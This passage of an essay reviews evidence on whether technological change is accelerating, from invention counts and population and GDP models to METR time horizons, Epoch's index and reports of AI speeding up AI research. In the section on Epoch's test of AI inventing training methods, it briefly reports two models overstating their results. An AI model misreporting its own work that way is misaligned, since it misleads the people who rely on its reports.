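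Later data also fit his examples poorly. He fitted American oil production with a single S-curve, but fracking then opened new fields, and in 2024 the United States produced over a third more crude oil than in 1970, the peak year of the earlier boom. He also expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow by less than a factor of eight before levelling off. His reference point was Intel's 2012 Poulson processor, which has about 3 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, a different type of chip released in 2022, has 80 billion.

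Modis made two forecasts that are easier to check. He expected internet use to level off at 72 percent of people in the United States, at not much above 67 percent in the European Union, and at 33 percent in the rest of the world. He allowed for later growth, but only after a lull of about ten years. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that about 6 billion people, roughly three-quarters of humanity, were online in 2025. Excluding the United States and the EU, where the share is above 90 percent, about 70 percent of people are online, more than double his 33 percent ceiling.

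Modis also found that a logistic curve fitted American GDP three times better than an exponential, and predicted that growth would progressively slow from 2013. Real GDP grew by about 2.4 percent a year from 2013 to 2023, compared with 1.8 percent in the previous ten years. The financial crisis lowered the earlier average, which makes the later decade look stronger by comparison. Growth in both decades was slower than in the 1950s and 1960s, so Modis had grounds for rejecting a steady exponential, but the further slowdown he predicted did not happen.

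Kurzweil replied in a comment printed with Modis's chapter, repeating his argument that new S-curves replace old ones. He said GDP and the number of internet users were irrelevant because his thesis concerned the price and capacity of information technology. But Modis had taken both examples from charts in Kurzweil's own book. Modis had also already answered the main argument, saying that a chain of S-curves has an overall S-curve of its own, which must also level off.

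Both can be right, because the overall ceiling may be very far away. Kurzweil calculated from the physics of computation that there was still room for a trillions-fold improvement. Vinge, in another comment on the chapter, asked how much computation and software it would take to exceed human intelligence. If the amount needed is below the ceiling, the curve will pass it before flattening, but the curve's shape cannot show what that amount is.

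### Counting inventions per head

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) uses a much longer list of 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century, taken from *The History of Science and Technology*, a chronology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center in California, divided the number of events per year by world population and plotted the average for each decade. The curve he fitted peaks in 1873, at about 16 events a year per billion people. He projected that in 2024 it would fall below three, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. His second measure, patents granted to US residents per head of the US population, peaked around 1915.

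Huebner's result depends heavily on dividing by population. Multiplying his fitted curve by world population gives total rates of about 22 events a year in 1873, 41 around 1980 and 36 in 2000. The peak moves from 1873 to around 1980, and the fall after it is small. Huebner divided by population because he wanted to know how hard it had become for an average person to develop something new. The total is a better measure of whether history is speeding up, and none of the milestone lists adjusts for population.

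One objection is that most of the people added to the world's population in the twentieth century lived in poor countries and had little chance to do research. Huebner accepted this and offered the American patent figures partly as an answer. But the decline in patents per person has reversed. John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, pointed out that newer figures were already at 95 percent of the peak, according to Bailey's *Creative Accounting* (2005). By 2019 US residents were receiving about 500 patents per million people a year, up from fewer than 400 at the old peak. This doesn't prove that Americans have become more inventive, because patent law has changed a great deal, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes.

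Another disagreement is over what counts as an innovation. Smart argued that much progress now happens out of sight, inside existing products. A Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars, but the technology under the hood is very different. In Adler's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), Huebner replied that if historians of technology did not notice a change, it was probably minor. Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner's list was arbitrary. A 2012 study by Michael Woodley, cited by the Adam Smith Institute, provides some evidence against Kurzweil's objection. It found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's index and figures from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. But Murray's survey stops in 1950, so it cannot confirm a decline after that.

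Modis, also interviewed by Adler, took a position between Huebner and Kurzweil. He thought the rate of change was at its peak, with as much change still to come as had already happened, and he expected a long decline rather than the steep one Huebner predicted.

Historians also take time to recognise what matters, which makes the recent past look emptier than it was. In 2024 John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks that they had done mainly in the 1980s. Anyone compiling a chronology in 2004 had much less reason to include that work. This bias is the opposite of recency bias, and a list can have both. Bunch and Hellemans have 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, most of which a later historian would probably cut. Modis recalls being told that he should have included Facebook. We can't conclude much from the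 last few decades of such a list unless we know which bias is stronger. Scoring Huebner's forecast for 2024 properly would require a new chronology compiled by the same rules, preferably some decades from now.

### Whether research yields less than it did

Economists have compared the results of research with the effort that goes into it. Webster (2017) summarized an early version of work by Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and their co-authors, who found that the number of researchers had risen for decades while productivity growth had stayed low or fallen. In the final version, published in 2020, they estimated that the yield of American research effort halves about every 13 years. They also found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

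This is better evidence than a list of inventions, since nobody had to judge which events were historic. But it shows that each advance takes more research, not necessarily that progress is slowing. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because companies kept hiring more researchers. Progress slows only when research effort grows too slowly to offset the decline in output per researcher. The Center for Global Development expects that to happen eventually, because the world is producing fewer potential innovators. AI that does research could add to the effort in place of the missing people.

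The most widely reported recent evidence is more doubtful. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published an analysis of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation* describes the result as a drop in innovation of at least 90 percent, but the analysis measured only how later authors cite a work. A work scores close to +1, and counts as disruptive, if they cite it without the earlier works in its reference list. It scores close to −1 if they cite it together with those earlier works. The average score fell steeply after 1945.

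A work with no recorded references automatically gets the highest score. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues reported that many of these papers and patents did contain references, which the database had missed. These errors were more common in older records, so they made the past look more disruptive. Most of the decline disappeared when Holst's team removed them. Park and his co-authors replied that a decline remained after they allowed for the problem. Other critics have pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers the score even if science hasn't changed. Until researchers settle this, the citation data add little to what Bloom and his colleagues found.

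### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a reason why research might get harder. They argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. Faster computers would not be enough for a singularity by 2045, they wrote, because somebody would also have to write the software, which would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.

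AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* identifies three routes to human-level AI in Allen and Greaves' argument: understanding the brain, copying it, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three would take too long. AI Impacts objected that they gave no measure of how fast each field was moving or how far it had to go, so a reader could not tell whether progress was too slow to reach human-level AI by a particular date.

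*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes Kurzweil's reply that the brain is simpler than it looks. Its design has to fit in the genome, which he put at tens of millions of bytes after removing repetition, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Most of the wiring must therefore repeat a smaller number of patterns, which engineers could discover and imitate. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) objected more simply that people can build a working model of something they do not understand.

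Cannon's objection has held up best. Today's language models write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Their developers trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and then on tasks with checkable answers. They did this without first working out how human cognition operates, and they still cannot fully explain how the models work. The premise that capable software requires a prior science of the mind was therefore wrong. Kurzweil was right that software would keep improving, but he had placed much of his hope in detailed reverse-engineering of the brain, which contributed little.

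The figures from Bloom and his colleagues still support the general idea of a complexity brake. It may also apply to AI research, where each advance could be harder than the last. But Allen and Greaves used it to argue that progress towards human-level AI would be slow, and the progress of the last few years has counted against that prediction.

### Korotayev's turning point

Korotayev also thinks the acceleration is ending, although his hyperbola is the strongest statistical evidence that it happened. He interprets his date of 2029 as a sign of an inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, and he thinks this change began around 1973. He compares the milestones with world population, which followed a hyperbola until the early 1970s and then fell below it, long before the date at which the formula gives an infinite population.

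A hyperbola has no inflection point, so this interpretation cannot come from the fitted equation. The equation implies only that the old pattern has to break before 2029, whether through a gentle slowdown, a collapse or a long period of fast but steady change. Korotayev also cites the studies by Modis and Huebner in support, but those have the weaknesses described above.

If AI is the milestone that followed the internet, the gap after 1995 was 28 years. His equation puts it at about 17, so by this rough check the milestone rate has fallen well behind the hyperbola. The rate is still higher than it was between 1950 and 1995, when the gap was 45 years. The milestones alone are therefore evidence only that the rate is rising more slowly than the hyperbola predicts.

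## What measurements of population, output and AI show

World population and economic output can be compared across centuries without anyone having to choose which events count as milestones. If growth in these figures also sped up, memory alone cannot explain the acceleration. But the early figures contain errors, because historians reconstruct them from partial censuses, tax records and archaeological remains.

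### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted a hyperbola to them, N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99, with a typical error of about 7 percent. The formula reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions.

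| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

*Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) points out that population was still slightly above the formula's curve in 1994, halfway between the article and its predicted doomsday. But the growth rate had peaked long before, at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020). The formula predicted only 1.7 percent that year. By 1994 it predicted 3 percent, about twice the real rate. Population had risen far enough above the curve that growth could lag for some twenty years before the total fell below it.

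Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated how closely earlier observers could have dated doomsday from the population figures up to their own time: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This bears on Kelly's claim that a singularity looks close from any date, because even with an error of 300 years, Charlemagne's estimate would have fallen in 1727 at the earliest, nine centuries after his death. If the acceleration were only an effect of memory, the estimate would have fallen in or near his own lifetime. But Charlemagne had no such figures, and the ones for his period are modern reconstructions, which weakens the test.

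The end date is also less certain than a specific Friday implies. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* has an interactive version of the curve, which still fits reasonably well when doomsday is moved to about 2100 and the exponent is raised to 1.17.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave a reason to expect a hyperbola. He started from the fact that one person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, technology A improves at a rate proportional to population p:

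(dA/dt)/A = g·p

He then assumed, following Malthus, that better technology leads to more people and not to richer ones. Land is fixed, so output per person is A·p^(α−1), with α below 1, and it falls as the land fills up. Population grows until output per person is down to the subsistence level m, which gives p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)). Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology:

(dp/dt)/p = g·p/(1−α)

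The growth rate is proportional to the population itself, and the solution is a hyperbola.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut off several populations from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest land mass should have advanced fastest. By 1500, Africa, Europe and Asia together had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania had a similar density to Australia but simpler tools, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Some later estimates put the population of the Americas at around 60 million, four times Kremer's figure, but the Americas would still rank second in density.

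The comparison is persuasive about the direction of the effect, but it has only five cases, and larger land masses also have more plant and animal species to domesticate. It cannot show that growth was proportional to population, which the hyperbola requires.

### Roodman's random-growth model

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, studied gross world product, the total output of the world economy. His series runs from $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the early part of the series is largely the population series multiplied by a constant.

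In Roodman's model, shocks such as plagues and inventions change the size of the economy and so affect all later growth. Earlier researchers had fitted a smooth curve and treated deviations from it as errors. The model's underlying growth rate is roughly s·y^B, where y is output and s is a constant. Output grows exponentially if B is 0 and becomes infinite at a finite date if B is above 0. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55. Half of the simulations starting from 2019 reached infinity by 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

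He does not expect infinite output. He tested the model on historical data by fitting it, for each date, only to earlier figures and then simulating output at that date. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, while the last four, from 1990 on, were all at low percentiles. If the model were correct, the figures would have been spread evenly across the percentiles. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than the model predicts, and growth in the last half-century has been slower and steadier than predicted.

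On Roodman's curve towards 2047, output should have been growing by about 6.4 percent a year in 2019 and by 8.5 percent in 2026. Actual growth fell short of this, averaging 3.7 percent between 2000 and 2019, and has lately been closer to 3. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still has a median of 2047. He presents the result as an outside view, to weigh against the ordinary expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 percent or less.

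### A smooth curve or a few jumps

The main challenge to this work is Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Garfinkel traced the early data and found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE apparently all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also looked at archaeological datasets that economists had not used, and found the best-grounded ones at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. Growth certainly rose around the industrial revolution, but a single jump then explains the evidence at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers.

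Kremer's own population figures, listed in Jones (1999), *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, rise from 7 million in 4000 BCE to 50 million in 1000 BCE. If the growth rate were proportional to population, it should have increased sevenfold over those three millennia, but it stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 percent a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. From 1 to 1000 CE the population rose from 170 to 265 million, or only 0.04 percent a year. These figures are weak evidence against the hyperbola, since the earliest of them come from that same paragraph, but they do mean that its good fit depends heavily on the last few centuries.

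Roodman replied in the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that Garfinkel had tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether it is above 0. He accepted that growth may have come in separate jumps, possibly all in the past. But jumps do not rule out another explosion. The economist Robin Hanson described history as a few exponential periods, each much faster than the last, and extrapolated to a next one in which the economy doubles in days or weeks. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data. A firmer conclusion will probably require better data from archaeologists.

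Whether growth could accelerate again depends partly on why it stopped accelerating. Economists often write the production of ideas as dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ, where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and a φ below 1 means that further percentage gains get harder. If φ is below 1 and L grows at a constant percentage rate, technology eventually does too. Such models therefore give no reason to expect growth to have accelerated since 1880, as Tom Davidson noted in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. But if better technology also adds researchers, so that L is proportional to A^ψ, then dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ+λψ), and growth is hyperbolic when φ + λψ is greater than 1.

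In Kremer's model of a farming economy, extra output fed more people, who produced more ideas. That link between output and ideas weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can spend revenue on computers to run more AI systems that do research.

### Two AI trends

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known trend in AI capabilities. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. The original 2025 version estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set of tasks and changed its testing software. With these changes, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according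 to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. The implied growth rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

METR therefore fixed the definition in advance but not the tasks. Its staff chose mainly software problems that a computer can mark, the kind of work AI companies can most easily train their models on. The measurements are weakest for long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), human testers had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the rest are estimates.

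These problems matter most for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If both estimates are right, the horizon doubled in little more than two months, but the low end of the range would mean no improvement. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

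METR's trend line is an exponential on a linear time axis, so it does not reach infinity at any date. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, but it compared them only on models released up to March 2025. METR rejects an S-curve because the trend has not slowed, but the data cannot show where a ceiling might be, as is true early in any S-curve. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* suggests why the trend could slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly raising the share of computing they spent on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and that share cannot keep rising for long.

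So far, extrapolating the trend has produced forecasts that were too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

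The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In late 2025 Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from 8 before. The index has no doubling time, because its zero point is arbitrary. Its shape also can't show whether progress is exponential or hyperbolic, because a different scale would change the shape of the curve. The top two models on the index are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

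The table puts the dispute's questions to each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Who chose the contents | Time axis | Rival curves | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone lists | Authors looking back | Logarithmic in Kurzweil's charts | Selective memory gives the same hyperbola | Better tools speed up the next step |
| Population and output | Nobody, but early figures are guesses | Calendar years | A few jumps fit about as well | More people, more ideas; weaker since the 1970s |
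| METR's time horizon | METR, which has revised the tasks | Model release date | S-curve with a distant ceiling | Computing, better training, possibly AI research by AI |
| Epoch's index | Epoch, from existing benchmarks | Model release date | Depends on the scale | The same |

A milestone list is a reminder that the pace of change has risen enormously before, so today's pace need not stay the same. Forecasters cannot use it to date a singularity, and it contains no information about any particular AI system. The AI series are a reasonable guide for a few more doublings on similar tasks, though predictions about next year's models based on them can turn out wrong, as Cotra's did. Neither METR's horizon nor Epoch's index measures how much AI progress changes the world.

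### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was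 not the explanation.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

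Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements could both be true if research is getting harder and AI is supplying the extra effort needed to keep the rate steady.

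Direct tests of AI's ability to do AI research give mixed results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Models do better at assisting people with well-defined work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a randomly assigned model. Those with Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This pilot covered one task and compared two models, so it does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. METR (2026) thought the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research,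 but was uncertain.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that better algorithms have driven the recent growth in AI capabilities more than larger training runs have. If so, AI that finds better algorithms is improving the input that has recently contributed most. But researchers need computers to test their ideas, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource".

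In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about AI's share. If labour and experiments contribute equally to research, speeding it up through labour alone takes the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises her rough estimate to 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. Such reports need caution because experienced programmers in a METR trial with early-2025 tools thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

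Cotra writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is Kremer's feedback with AI in place of people. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The doubling at Anthropic also rules out the strictest view of the second link, that a shortage of computers for experiments would already have stopped any speed-up. But that shortage could still take effect later, and he considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

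One year of faster progress is a short record to extrapolate from. For example, world population was growing faster in 1968 than von Foerster's equation predicted, but by about 1975 it was growing more slowly.
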